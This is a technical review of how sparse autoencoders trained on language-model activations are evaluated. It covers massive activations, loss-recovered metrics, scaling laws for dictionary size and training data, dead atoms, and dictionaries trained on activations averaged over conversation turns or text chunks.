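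Most of the public suites that Delisle and Tan checked are much less affected, because their creators exclude special tokens or normalise activations. For the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the content error was typically 2 to 5% larger than the total error. For Gemma Scope 2, it was typically about twice the total error. One of its dictionaries for Gemma 3 1B missed 6% of the total variance and 13% of the variance outside PC1. Normalisation explains the low ratio for OpenAI's dictionaries. For the same GPT-2 dictionary, the content error was 1.03 times the total error on normalised activations but 10.9 times the total error on the original ones.

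### Removing the direction before training

Delisle and Tan also changed the training. They found PC1 from a sample of activations, subtracted each activation's component along it and trained the autoencoder on what remained. When they put a reconstruction into the language model, they added the removed component back, so the model still got the large values it depends on. This requires one extra coefficient per input.

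In Qwen-2.5-7B, the content error fell by a third, from 33.0% to 21.8%. In the other eight models with reported results, it fell by only 0.8 to 4.9% of its previous value. The error probably fell because the atoms no longer had to reconstruct PC1. On tokens with massive activations, the ordinary dictionaries for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B used about 63 of their 64 active atoms on directions partly aligned with PC1. The Qwen dictionaries used about 27 this way even on ordinary tokens. The extra coefficient is not the main reason for the improvement. With 63 active atoms plus the PC1 coefficient, for the same total of 64, the Qwen dictionaries kept 99.4% of the improvement, and those for three other models kept 68 to 80%.

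The fix had a larger effect on which atoms appear important. Delisle and Tan measured an atom's importance by setting its coefficient to zero and recording how much worse the language model predicted text. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important atoms had no close match in a dictionary trained from another random start, compared with about 27 of 50 atoms chosen at random.

For example, suppose PC1 is the direction (1, 0) and a dictionary must reconstruct (60, 0). It can use the atom (1, 0) with a coefficient of 60, or the atoms (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) with a coefficient of 50 each, since their second entries cancel. Both solutions are exact, and a space with many dimensions has infinitely many such pairs, so different runs end up with different ones. Removing one atom of the pair leaves (30, ±40), which is too small along PC1 and has a large error in a direction where the input was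 zero. The atom then appears extremely important, although another run might have no atom like it.

TopK training does not penalise the size of the coefficients, so it does not favour any of these solutions. An L1 penalty favours the single atom, because its coefficient is 60 and the pair's coefficients add up to 100. Adding a penalty of this kind to GPT-2's TopK dictionaries raised the share of the top 50 atoms with a match in another run from 6% to 95%, while the content error stayed at 14%. Removing PC1 before training also raised this share in the affected models, from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Neither change makes training runs agree in general. Across whole dictionaries, only 44 to 68% of atoms had a match after PC1 was removed.

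Filtering out the longest activations before training made GPT-2 dictionaries slightly better on ordinary tokens, but their squared error over all tokens was 3.5 times the variance. Another alternative, whitening, rescales the principal directions to have roughly equal variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it reduced the content error by 39%, slightly more than removing PC1 did. But it raised the total error to 2.4 times its previous value, so a researcher who looked only at total variance would have rejected it.

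### Putting the reconstruction back into the network

A behavioural check avoids having to decide which directions to count. Researchers run the language model on text, replace the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions and run the later layers on those. They then measure how much the cross-entropy loss rises. This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. A rise of 0.1 means that p falls by about 10% on a typical token.

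A dictionary with a higher FVE can still raise the model's loss more when its reconstructions replace the activations. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, this replacement raised Qwen-2.5-7B's loss by 0.115, although the dictionary explained 99.96% of the variance. Gemma-2-9B's loss rose by only 0.080 with a dictionary that explained 93.3%. Removing PC1 before training the dictionaries reduced the rise by 44% in Qwen, to 0.065, and by 0.6 to 10.6% in the other models. The rise in loss tracks reconstruction error more closely within one family of dictionaries. Gao and colleagues found that when they fixed the number of active atoms and varied only the dictionary size, the rise in loss followed the squared error along a smooth curve. At the same squared error, though, TopK dictionaries raised the loss less than dictionaries with other gates.

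Many papers convert the rise in loss into a percentage called loss recovered. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, an earlier version of their paper on gated autoencoders, define it as

loss recovered = 1 − (L_rec − L_orig) / (L_zero − L_orig)

Here L_orig is the model's normal loss, L_rec is the loss when the dictionary's reconstructions replace the activations, and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace them (zero ablation). A perfect dictionary scores 100%, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used benchmark, kept the zero baseline.

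Zeros are a very weak baseline. The residual stream carries everything the earlier layers computed, so zeroing it ruins the model's predictions and makes the denominator very large. Gao and colleagues report that their dictionary of 16 million atoms recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure. But with the dictionary's reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. They consider the comparison with a weaker model more natural, although it requires knowing how loss falls with training computation for the same family of models.

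The baseline also varies across a network. Two of the dictionaries that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues trained on MLP outputs in Pythia-2.8B raised the loss by almost the same amount, 0.0079 at layer 16 and 0.0076 at layer 20. Their loss recovered was 80.3% and 94.3%, because zeroing the output raised the loss by 0.04 at layer 16 and by 0.13 at layer 20. At one site in Gemma-7B, loss recovered exceeded 100%. Replacing the activations there with their mean improved the model's predictions on the evaluation text, which differed from Google's training text. The plain rise in loss, reported next to the original loss, would be easier to interpret in all these cases.

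A dictionary can raise the loss only slightly even if its atoms don't match the network's features. Karvonen and colleagues found that better scores on such measures do not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial data with known features, the dictionaries that explained the most variance matched those features poorly.

### The GPT-2 dictionaries of 2024

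In February 2024, Bloom released an early and popular set of 12 dictionaries, described in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Each has about 25,000 atoms and was trained with an L1 penalty on 300 million tokens of web text. The original model's loss was 3.3. The results below, for seven of the 12 layers, illustrate how to read such figures.

| Layer | Variance explained | Active atoms | Loss with reconstructions |
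|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15% | 12 | 3.32 |
| 1 | 98.37% | 15 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 96.97% | 26 | 3.48 |
| 6 | 93.90% | 50 | 3.44 |
| 9 | 92.05% | 71 | 3.45 |
| 10 | 91.12% | 54 | 3.52 |
| 11 | 93.30% | 59 | 3.57 |

The 99% at layer 0 is less impressive than it looks, because Bloom took the activations before each layer. Those at layer 0 are just the embeddings of the token and its position, and contain nothing the model computed from the context. Across layers, a dictionary that explains more variance also doesn't always raise the model's loss less. The dictionary for layer 3 explained five percentage points more variance than the one for layer 9, but raised the loss slightly more.

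A reader who tried to replicate the results noticed that Bloom had not subtracted the mean when computing the variance. Bloom agreed and recomputed the figures for the layers in question with the mean subtracted, but they hardly changed.

Readers disagreed more about the size of the loss. Another reader called a rise of 0.3 substantial, roughly the gap between Pythia models of 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and pointed out that each figure came from inserting one dictionary at a time. A third replied that the comparison was loose, because GPT-2 and Pythia use different text and tokenisers, but guessed that it was roughly right. The rise would have looked small if reported as loss recovered. If zeroing the stream reduced GPT-2 to guessing uniformly among its 50,257 tokens, the loss would be about 10.8, and even the dictionary for layer 11 would score 96%.

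The replication also failed at first because the replicator used longer passages than Bloom, who had trained and evaluated the dictionaries on passages of 128 tokens. The loss was much worse on the longer passages. When the replicator limited passages to 128 tokens, the results matched Bloom's. GPT-2 learns a separate vector, called a position embedding, for each position in a passage, and one commenter suspected that the loss was worse because the dictionaries had not been trained on the vectors for positions beyond 128.

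## How much variance does a dictionary of a given size explain?

A dictionary of 16,000 atoms explains about 65% of the variance in the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, and one of 128,000 atoms explains about 72%. Both have 32 atoms active on an average token. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) report these figures in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, where they varied only the number of atoms. They trained each BatchTopK dictionary on 1.28 billion activations from web text, counting repeats. They scaled every activation to length 1 and measured the variance explained on a million held-out tokens.

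| Atoms | Variance explained | Gain from doubling | Distinct activations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 65.3% | | 20 million |
| 32,000 | 68.1% | 2.8 points | 40 million |
| 64,000 | 70.3% | 2.2 points | 80 million |
| 128,000 | 72.0% | 1.7 points | 160 million |

Each gain is a little over three quarters of the one before. A dictionary with eight times as many atoms as the smallest left only 19% less variance unexplained. If the gains kept shrinking at this rate, a million atoms would explain about 75% of the variance, and no dictionary would explain more than 78%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

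### A formula for size and data

Koriagin and colleagues fitted a formula to 96 runs, which covered the four sizes, three training lengths and eight levels of repetition:

EV = E∞ − A·D^(−α) − B·N^(−β)

EV is the fraction of variance explained. E∞, fitted at 0.760, is the value EV approaches as both the dictionary and the training data grow without limit. The second term is the loss from too few atoms, with A = 0.328 and α = 0.486. The third is the loss from too little data, with B = 0.440 and β = 0.477. The constants reproduce the measurements when D is in thousands of atoms and N is in millions of activations. N is an effective number, in which repeated activations count for less than new ones.

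For 128,000 atoms and 1.28 billion activations with no repeats, the formula subtracts 3.1 points for the limited dictionary and 1.5 for the limited data. This gives 71.4% of variance explained, compared with a measured 72.0%. For 16,000 atoms and the same data, the dictionary loss is 8.5 points and the formula gives 66.0%, compared with a measured 65.3%. Halving the dictionary loss takes 4.2 times as many atoms, and halving the data loss takes 4.3 times as much data.

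The ceiling is given to three decimal places but is less certain than that. It is an extrapolation, four points above the best dictionary in the main experiment. In the formula, each doubling gains 71% as much as the previous one, but the gains shrank more slowly in the longest training runs, which suggests a somewhat higher ceiling.

The formula also wrongly gives the same data loss for every dictionary size when no activations are repeated. It predicts a drop of 2.9 points for any number of atoms when training is cut from 1.28 billion activations to 128 million. The actual drop was 1.4 points with 16,000 atoms and 4.7 with 128,000. A short training run therefore hides much of the benefit of a large dictionary. After 128 million activations, the largest dictionary was only 3.4 points ahead of the smallest, compared with 6.7 after 1.28 billion.

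### How many distinct activations are enough

The last column of the table shows how many distinct activations each dictionary needs for training. Koriagin and colleagues kept the total number of training activations fixed and varied how many were distinct, repeating them to reach the total. The column gives the smallest number they tested that came within half a percentage point of the best result. This number doubles when the dictionary doubles in size, so each size needs about 1,250 distinct activations per atom.

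Repetition helps training fit the features that are already in the set, but it can't add one that is missing. A feature present on one activation in a million has a 37% chance of being absent from a million independent activations, and practically no chance of being absent from 20 million. (Real activations from the same passage are correlated, so this is only a rough guide.)

The formula's effective number N describes how quickly repetition stops helping:

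N = U·[1 + R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of distinct activations and R is the number of times training repeats them after the first pass. A repeat is nearly as good as new data while R is well below R*, but adds almost nothing once R is far above it. The fitted R* is about 24 for a dictionary of 16,000 atoms and 8 for one of 128,000. Training 128 times on the same 10 million activations is therefore equivalent to training once on about 250 million distinct activations for the smaller dictionary, and only 90 million for the larger.

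Storing all 1.28 billion activations would take 9.5 tebibytes, but the smallest dictionary needs only 20 million of them, which fit into 153 gibibytes.

### Other layers, models and texts

The choice of layer can affect the explained variance more than doubling the dictionary size does. With 32,000 atoms, Koriagin and colleagues' dictionaries explained 71.3% of the variance at layer 5 of Llama-3.1 8B, 68.1% at layer 15 and 69.7% at layer 25.

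The choice of model can matter even more. Dictionaries of the same size explained 74.3% of the variance near the middle of Qwen3-8B and 79.6% near the middle of Qwen3-1.7B. The second figure is higher than the fitted ceiling for Llama. The Qwen dictionaries' TopK gates probably aren't the reason, because TopK and BatchTopK gave almost identical results on Llama. The smaller Qwen model's advantage agrees with an earlier result from Gao and colleagues, who trained dictionaries with 32 active atoms on a series of models built like GPT-4. They needed more atoms in total to reach the same error on larger models.

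The kind of text made a smaller difference. Llama dictionaries trained on 640 million activations explained 66.7% of the variance on mathematical text, 68.0% on general web text and 71.6% on Python code. Each was trained on the same kind of text it was tested on.

### The effect of active atoms

All these figures are for dictionaries with about 32 active atoms per token, and raising that number helps more than adding atoms to the dictionary. Koriagin and colleagues also trained a JumpReLU dictionary of 32,000 atoms, which averaged about 100 active atoms per token. It explained 76.3% of the variance, compared with 68.0% for the BatchTopK dictionary with 32 active atoms and the same amount of training. It also slightly exceeded the 76.0% that the formula gives for an infinitely large dictionary with 32 active atoms.

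Both the gate and the number of active atoms differed in this comparison, so it can't separate their effects. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports results that can separate them, from TopK dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. These results are mean squared errors rather than fractions of the variance, so only the ratios between them are informative.

| Atoms | Error with 20 active | Error with 40 active |
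|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 3.11 | 2.50 |
| 16,384 | 2.63 | 2.08 |
| 65,536 | 2.35 | 1.82 |

Doubling the number of active atoms reduced the error by 20 to 23%, while quadrupling the size of the dictionary reduced it by only 11 to 17%. A dictionary of 16,384 atoms with 40 active had a lower error than one four times its size with 20 active.

In the same experiments, JumpReLU did worse than TopK at similar numbers of active atoms. With 16,384 atoms and about 20 active, its error was 2.95, compared with 2.63 for TopK. So the gate probably doesn't explain most of the eight-point gain in Koriagin and colleagues' study, although their model and recipe differed.

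More active atoms also mean more to interpret on every token. A dictionary with as many active atoms as the activation has entries can reconstruct the activation perfectly, but it isn't sparse. A figure for variance explained therefore means little without the number of active atoms.

### The GPT-4 scaling laws

Formulas of this kind date from 2024, when Gao and colleagues fitted two of them to dictionaries for GPT-4. (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had already studied scaling for a loss that combined reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty.) The first formula predicts the fraction of variance unexplained, L, from the number of atoms n and the number of active atoms k, for dictionaries trained until they stop improving:

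L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

The constants are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The formula is easier to read in the form that *The Geometric Wall* (2026) gives it, A(k)·n^(−α(k)) + B(k). The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second is a floor that depends only on the number of active atoms. With 32 active atoms, the formula becomes

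L = 1.49·n^(−0.163) + 0.199

and with 256 active atoms it becomes

L = 2.56·n^(−0.250) + 0.167

Using more active atoms lowers the error that even a very large dictionary would leave, and makes enlarging the dictionary more effective. Each doubling of the dictionary removes 11% of the reducible error with 32 active atoms and 16% with 256.

According to the formula, a dictionary of 131,072 atoms with 32 active explains 58% of the variance. Increasing the number of active atoms eightfold, to 256, would raise this to 70%. So would keeping 32 active and making the dictionary 128 times larger, at 16.8 million atoms.

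Gao and colleagues say the formula holds only while k is small compared with the number of entries in an activation. In GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 entries, the trends bent noticeably at 512 active atoms, and the error became much less sensitive to dictionary size.

The second formula predicts the lowest error that a given amount of computation can buy, without requiring training to finish:

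L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056·C^(−0.084)

C is the computation used to train the dictionary, as a fraction of what OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-4. Because the exponent is small, halving the reducible part takes 2^(1/0.084), or about 3,800, times the computation. At C = 0.00001, the formula gives 23.7% of the variance unexplained, of which 14.7 points are reducible. Halving those 14.7 points would take nearly 4% of GPT-4's pretraining computation and still leave 16.4% of the variance unexplained. Using as much computation to train the dictionary as to pretrain GPT-4 would leave 14.6% unexplained.

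Gao and colleagues doubted that this second formula was a good guide to quality. A larger dictionary has more freedom to fit the activations, so a lower error does not necessarily mean better atoms, which are what researchers want from training.

The two formulas also give different floors, even though both describe dictionaries for GPT-4 and use the same measure of error. The second gives 9%, while the first gives 20% with 32 active atoms and 17% with 256. Gao and colleagues at first expected no floor, because a large enough autoencoder can in principle reconstruct anything, but both formulas fitted much better with one. The difference suggests that the data show that the curve flattens but not where it levels off, and Koriagin and colleagues' ceiling of 76% deserves the same caution.

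The data requirements look different in the two studies. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training a dictionary of n atoms on GPT-4 grew as n^0.65, so doubling the dictionary required about 57% more tokens. They noted that this can't continue forever, because the training each atom receives would shrink towards zero. Koriagin and colleagues found that the requirement doubled each time the dictionary doubled, but they counted distinct activations, not the total length of training.

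### Dictionaries with millions of atoms

Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-atom dictionary on a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4. They stopped before training had finished because they had limited computation, so the 70% that their first formula gives for this size with 32 active atoms is not a measurement of this dictionary. Only 7% of its atoms were dead, meaning they were not active on any of 10 million tokens.

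At about the same time, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) described three dictionaries for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a public Anthropic model. The dictionaries used ReLU gates with an L1 penalty, and each explained at least 65% of the variance with an average of fewer than 300 active atoms per token.

| Atoms | Dead atoms | Atoms in use |
|---|---|---|
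| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary had 32 times as many atoms as the smallest but only about 11 times as many in use. It also had fewer atoms in use than the GPT-4 dictionary, which was half its size. The 65% is a lower bound for all three dictionaries, so it doesn't show how much variance the extra atoms explained. Templeton and colleagues report that their training loss, which includes the L1 penalty, fell roughly as a power law in computation. As computation increased, the best number of atoms grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. Larger dictionaries therefore had less training per atom, which may be one reason so many of their atoms went unused.

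Dead atoms explain no variance, so a dictionary's effective size can be smaller than its nominal size. Gao and colleagues found that without countermeasures, up to 90% of atoms died. They prevented most of these deaths by initializing the encoder as a copy of the atoms and adding a second loss term that trains dead atoms to reconstruct the residual error.

The share of atoms in use also depends on the gate. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, a TopK dictionary of 65,536 atoms with 20 active at a time used 90% of its atoms, while a JumpReLU dictionary of the same size with 19 active used only 22%. Dead atoms also occur outside language models. In *Med-SegLens*, Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) trained BatchTopK dictionaries on networks that outline tumours in brain scans. They tried dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as large as the activations and chose 16 because larger dictionaries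 had substantially more dead atoms.

### A vision model at 99.8%

Some published figures are far higher than any of these. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 8,192 atoms on ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image classifier fine-tuned to recognise 70 families of aircraft. The classifier's last stage produces a 768-entry activation for each square of a 7-by-7 grid over the photograph. The dictionary explained 99.78% of the variance in these activations on photographs kept out of training.

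Sharma does not report how many atoms were active, and the training loss gives reason to suspect that there were many. It adds 0.01 times the average coefficient to the mean squared error, and that average runs over all 8,192 atoms, including the inactive ones. If the mean squared error is likewise an average over the 768 entries, multiplying the whole loss by 768 puts it in the usual form:

‖x − x̂‖² + 0.0009 Σᵢ zᵢ

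With this penalty, an atom that doesn't overlap with others stays active at any strength above about 0.0005. How low that threshold is depends on the size of the activations, which Sharma centred but did not rescale. If several hundred atoms are active at each position, the dictionary uses nearly as many numbers as the activation contains, so explaining 99.78% of the variance is unremarkable.

These activations may also be easier to reconstruct. Every photograph shows an aircraft, cropped to its bounding box, and the last stage of a classifier trained on 70 aircraft families may vary along far fewer directions than the middle of a language model. Counting the nonzero coefficients on the test photographs would show which explanation matters more.

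### Which figures can be compared

The table below puts these results side by side. For the GPT-4 rows, the variance explained comes from Gao and colleagues' first formula.

| Model and layer | Atoms | Active atoms | Variance explained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, layer 15 | 16,000 | 32 | 65.3% | Koriagin and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1 8B, layer 15 | 32,000 | 32 | 68.1% | Koriagin and colleagues |
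| Llama-3.1 8B, layer 15 | 128,000 | 32 | 72.0% | Koriagin and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1 8B, layer 15 | 32,000 | about 100 | 76.3% | Koriagin and colleagues |
| Qwen3-1.7B, near the middle | 32,000 | 32 | 79.6% | Koriagin and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1 8B, middle | 16,384 | 64 | 99.2% | *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* |
| GPT-4, five sixths through | 131,072 | 32 | 58% | Gao and colleagues |
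| GPT-4, five sixths through | 131,072 | 256 | 70% | Gao and colleagues |
| GPT-4, five sixths through | 16.8 million | 32 | 70% | Gao and colleagues |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle | 1.0 to 33.6 million | under 300 | at least 65% | Templeton and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, last stage | 8,192 | not reported | 99.78% | Sharma |

Among the measured dictionaries, only the first three rows isolate the effect of size. The dictionary in the fourth row has a different gate and number of active atoms from the one in the second, and had half as much training. The Qwen row is for a different model and gate. The three GPT-4 rows are predictions and can be compared with each other.

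Dictionary size can't account for the gap between the GPT-4 and Llama rows, where 131,072 atoms explain much less variance than 128,000. The models, layer depths and text also differ. Gao and colleagues used passages of only 64 tokens and found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, so passage length alone can change the figure.

The two Llama dictionaries with about 16,000 atoms explain 99.2% and 65.3% of the variance, a gap of 34 points, although they come from the same model and nearly the same depth. Most of the gap comes from the dominant direction that massive activations create. Outside that direction, the 99.2% falls to 74.5%. The dictionary with the higher score also had 64 active atoms, while the other, Koriagin and colleagues' smallest, had 32. If doubling the active atoms cuts the error by about a fifth, as it did in Gemma, the 65.3% would rise to about 73%, close to the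 74.5%.

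## What changes when activations are averaged before training?

Averaging activations over a span of text removes much of what differs from token to token and keeps what the tokens have in common. Dictionaries trained on these averages have more atoms for the subject or style of a passage and fewer for particular words. They can also explain a large share of the variance of the averages, but this variance is smaller than that of single tokens and has different causes. The share explained is therefore not comparable with the share that a dictionary trained on single tokens explains.

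Researchers often call this averaging "pooling", but they also use the word for other procedures. One is mixing activations from many texts into one shuffled training set, which almost every project does. Shuffling changes which activations share a batch but not the activations themselves. Another is training one dictionary on several layers of a model.

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single dictionary on the residual stream at every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. With 32 active atoms, it left 8 to 11% of the variance unexplained in five Pythia models and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B. In the three Pythia models where they also trained a separate dictionary for each layer, the results were comparable. Many atoms were active at several layers over a large sample of text, but on any one token an atom was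 usually active at only one. A later design, the crosscoder, reconstructs all the layers at a token position from one set of coefficients. In its standard form, as defined in *fmxcoders* (2026), each layer has its own encoder and decoder matrices. Lawson and colleagues had tried something similar and dropped it, because shared coefficients can't show at which layer an atom is active. Massive activations affect crosscoders too. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, a crosscoder for two layers of Pythia-1.4B left 35% of the variance outside the first principal component unexplained, or 27% when that component bypassed the dictionary. *ReSAE* (2026) instead trains each later layer's dictionary only on what a linear map from the earlier layer fails to predict. Its dictionaries explained less variance but preserved the model's predictions better when reconstructions replaced several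 layers at once.

### Why averaging favours what tokens share

Suppose the activation at token t of a span is

xₜ = s + eₜ

where s is a part that all tokens in the span share, such as the language or the subject, and eₜ is specific to the token. By the law of total variance, the variance of single-token activations is the variance between spans plus the average variance within them:

Var(x) = Var(E[x | span]) + E[Var(x | span)]

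If the shared part has variance 1 and the token-specific part has variance 4, the total variance is 5 and the shared part accounts for 20% of it. Averaging n tokens leaves the shared part unchanged and, if the token-specific parts are independent, divides their variance by n. With 64 tokens, the total variance falls to 1 + 4/64 = 1.0625, and the shared part accounts for 94% of it.

A dictionary that perfectly reconstructed the shared part and nothing else would therefore explain 20% of the variance of single tokens and 94% of the variance of averages, though it would contain the same information about the text in both cases.

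Averaging helps less on real text, because nearby tokens also resemble each other in ways that don't last for the whole span. A quotation or a line of code may last only ten tokens, and its effects on those tokens partly add up instead of cancelling. Suppose the token-specific parts correlate at 0.8 for neighbouring tokens, 0.64 for tokens two apart, and so on. Averaging 64 of them then reduces their variance only about as much as averaging 8 independent ones, and the shared part rises to 66% of the total variance instead of 94%.

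Averages are also less sparse than single activations, because an average contains every feature that was present anywhere in the span. A feature with strength 1 on only one token out of 64 has strength 1/64 in the average, so a dictionary with a limited number of active atoms will usually leave it out.

### Dictionaries of conversation turns

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, averaged activations over each turn (one message from the user or the assistant) so that long conversations would have fewer active atoms to inspect. A dictionary for single tokens produces a new set of active atoms at every position. With 128 active atoms in each of four layers, a 250-token conversation with 10 turns has about 128,000 active atoms, compared with about 5,000 if each turn has one set.

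The autoencoder needed no changes, because an average has as many entries as a single activation. Der and colleagues averaged layer 19 activations from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct over each assistant turn in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. They trained a BatchTopK dictionary of 32,768 atoms, with an average of 128 active, for three passes over the resulting 1.58 million averages. For comparison, they trained a dictionary of the same size for one pass over the 266 million single tokens in the same data.

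That is only 48 distinct averages per atom. Koriagin and colleagues' dictionaries for single tokens needed about 1,250 distinct activations per atom, although that figure may not apply to averages.

The table gives the errors of the turn-averaged dictionary, the per-token dictionary and three other designs. Each has 32,768 atoms, of which an average of 128 are active.

| Dictionary | Error on single tokens | Error on averages |
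|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 1.799 | 0.097 |
| Per-token | 0.162 | 0.355 |
| Nested, half of the atoms for averages | 0.167 | 0.116 |
| Nested, a quarter of the atoms for averages | 0.169 | 0.120 |
| Decoupled, half of the atoms for averages | 0.212 | 0.128 |

An error of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a dictionary that always outputs zeros has an error of 1. The per-token dictionary's error was more than twice as high on averages as on single tokens. Der and colleagues say this is because averages are very unlike the activations it was trained on. The turn-averaged dictionary's error on single tokens was far above 1. Its encoder wasn't trained on activations with large token-specific parts, so it probably activated many overlapping atoms and counted the same component several times.

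Der and colleagues divided these errors by the raw squared length of the activations, not by their squared distance from the mean, so the errors aren't fractions of variance unexplained. The difference matters more for averages than for single tokens, because averaging reduces the variance but not the overall mean. In the example with variances of 1 and 4, suppose the overall mean has a squared length of 5. Single tokens then have an average squared length of 10, half of which is variance. For averages the figure is 6.06, of which only 1.06 is variance. An error of 0.1 on Der and colleagues' scale would therefore mean that 20% of the variance is unexplained for single tokens, but 57% for averages. So we can't conclude from 0.097 and 0.162 that averages are easier to reconstruct. We can still compare dictionaries within one column, because their errors have the same denominator.

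The last three rows are attempts to serve both purposes. The decoupled design uses one dictionary for the turn's average and another for the difference between each token's activation and that average, then adds the two reconstructions. The two dictionaries have to split the 128 active atoms, and the design's errors are the highest of the three. It also has a problem for causal experiments. Removing an atom from the averaged part shifts every token's activation in the turn equally, and subtracting the average cancels that shift, so the second dictionary's input doesn't change.

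The nested design is a single dictionary whose first part must also work alone, as in the Matryoshka dictionaries of Gemma Scope 2. Its loss is

Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + α ‖m − m̂‖²

where m is the turn's average and m̂ is a reconstruction of it from the first part of the dictionary only. Der and colleagues set α to 1 after trying values from 0.25 to 4. With two equal parts, the error was 20% higher than the turn-averaged dictionary's on averages and 3% higher than the per-token dictionary's on single tokens. That is a small price for one dictionary that handles both. In maps of how atoms in one layer affect those in later layers, the nested dictionaries also accounted for more of the model's computation than the per-token ones did.

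Averaging changed the atoms as expected. In one turn, the assistant said that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, when it is 88. The turn-averaged dictionary had an active atom for incorrect answers to puzzles about excluded digits, while the per-token dictionary had atoms for digits and numerical reasoning but none for the mistake. Der and colleagues picked this example by hand. In a larger test, a language model summarised 2,000 turns under 24 headings, such as topic, tone and certainty, and then judged which of two lists of atom descriptions fitted each summary more completely. The turn-averaged list won 87.9% of its comparisons.

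The size of that margin is doubtful. When Der and colleagues supplied the opening words of the judge's answer, a common way to control its format, the turn-averaged list won only 49.1% of the time. They attribute this result to the judge, because a second model given the same opening words still chose the turn-averaged list more often. That list also scored highest on a numerical measure of similarity between descriptions and summaries, but only narrowly, at 0.663 against 0.617 to 0.658 for the others.

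A dictionary trained on averaged activations from one kind of text doesn't work as well on averages from another. At layer 21, a dictionary trained only on assistant turns had an error of 0.088 on assistant turns and 0.272 on user turns. Training on both reduced the error on user turns to 0.101 and left the error on assistant turns at 0.088.

### Predicting the neighbouring passage

An autoencoder trained on averages still has to reproduce whatever wording and formatting survive in them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, therefore varied what the dictionary had to reconstruct. They cut documents into pairs of neighbouring chunks of 32 to 512 tokens, and ran the language model on each chunk separately so that neither chunk's activations contained information from the other. All three of their designs take a chunk's average as input:

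- Mean-Chunk reconstructs that same average.
- Cross-Chunk predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk.
- Joint-Chunk uses all its atoms to reconstruct the input and the first half of them to predict the neighbour.

Neighbouring passages often share a subject but not their exact words, so training a dictionary to predict the neighbour favours atoms that represent the subject. Each dictionary had 65,536 atoms, with an average of 128 active, and was trained on activations from layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base over a billion tokens of text. Wang and colleagues trained two single-token dictionaries on the same text. One was an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary, and the other, called Temporal, had an extra loss term that encourages similar codes for adjacent tokens.

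Mean-Chunk scored 93.8% on what Wang and colleagues call reference-normalised FVE, which is the dictionary's FVE divided by that of a reference predictor with the same task. For reconstruction, the reference is a perfect copy with an FVE of 1, so 93.8% is also the ordinary FVE. But it is the share of variance explained in averaged activations. In the idealised example, a dictionary that captured only the shared part would score about the same.

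The reference for predicting the neighbour is a small dense network, which explained 67.7% of the variance. So at least two thirds of the variance between chunk averages can be predicted from a different passage of the same document. This means real averages consist mostly of shared information, although the idealised 94% may be too high.

The normalised score can rise even when FVE falls on both tasks. When Wang and colleagues raised the weight on Joint-Chunk's prediction task from 0.25 to 1.5, its FVE fell from 92.6% to 89.7% for reconstruction and from 67.0% to 66.2% for prediction. The normalised score still rose from 93.6% to 93.8%, because it gave more weight to prediction, where the dictionary was closer to its reference.

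Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 atoms at random from each dictionary and showed a language model ten passages that strongly activated each atom. An atom counted as high-level if at least six passages shared a meaning or function that no rule about wording or format could explain. For Mean-Chunk, 34.8% of atoms passed, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK. At those rates, the full dictionaries would contain about 22,800 and 11,300 high-level atoms. The number of distinct concepts may be lower, since several atoms may represent the same one. Atoms for exact words fail the test by definition, but a dictionary needs them to reconstruct single tokens well.

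Wang and colleagues then used the dictionaries for retrieval. Given one chunk, the task was to find another from the same document that shared few words with it, among 749 candidates. The right chunk was among the top five 77.0% of the time with Cross-Chunk and 64.1% of the time with Temporal, the better of the two token dictionaries. Cross-Chunk had an advantage because it was trained to predict one part of a document from another.

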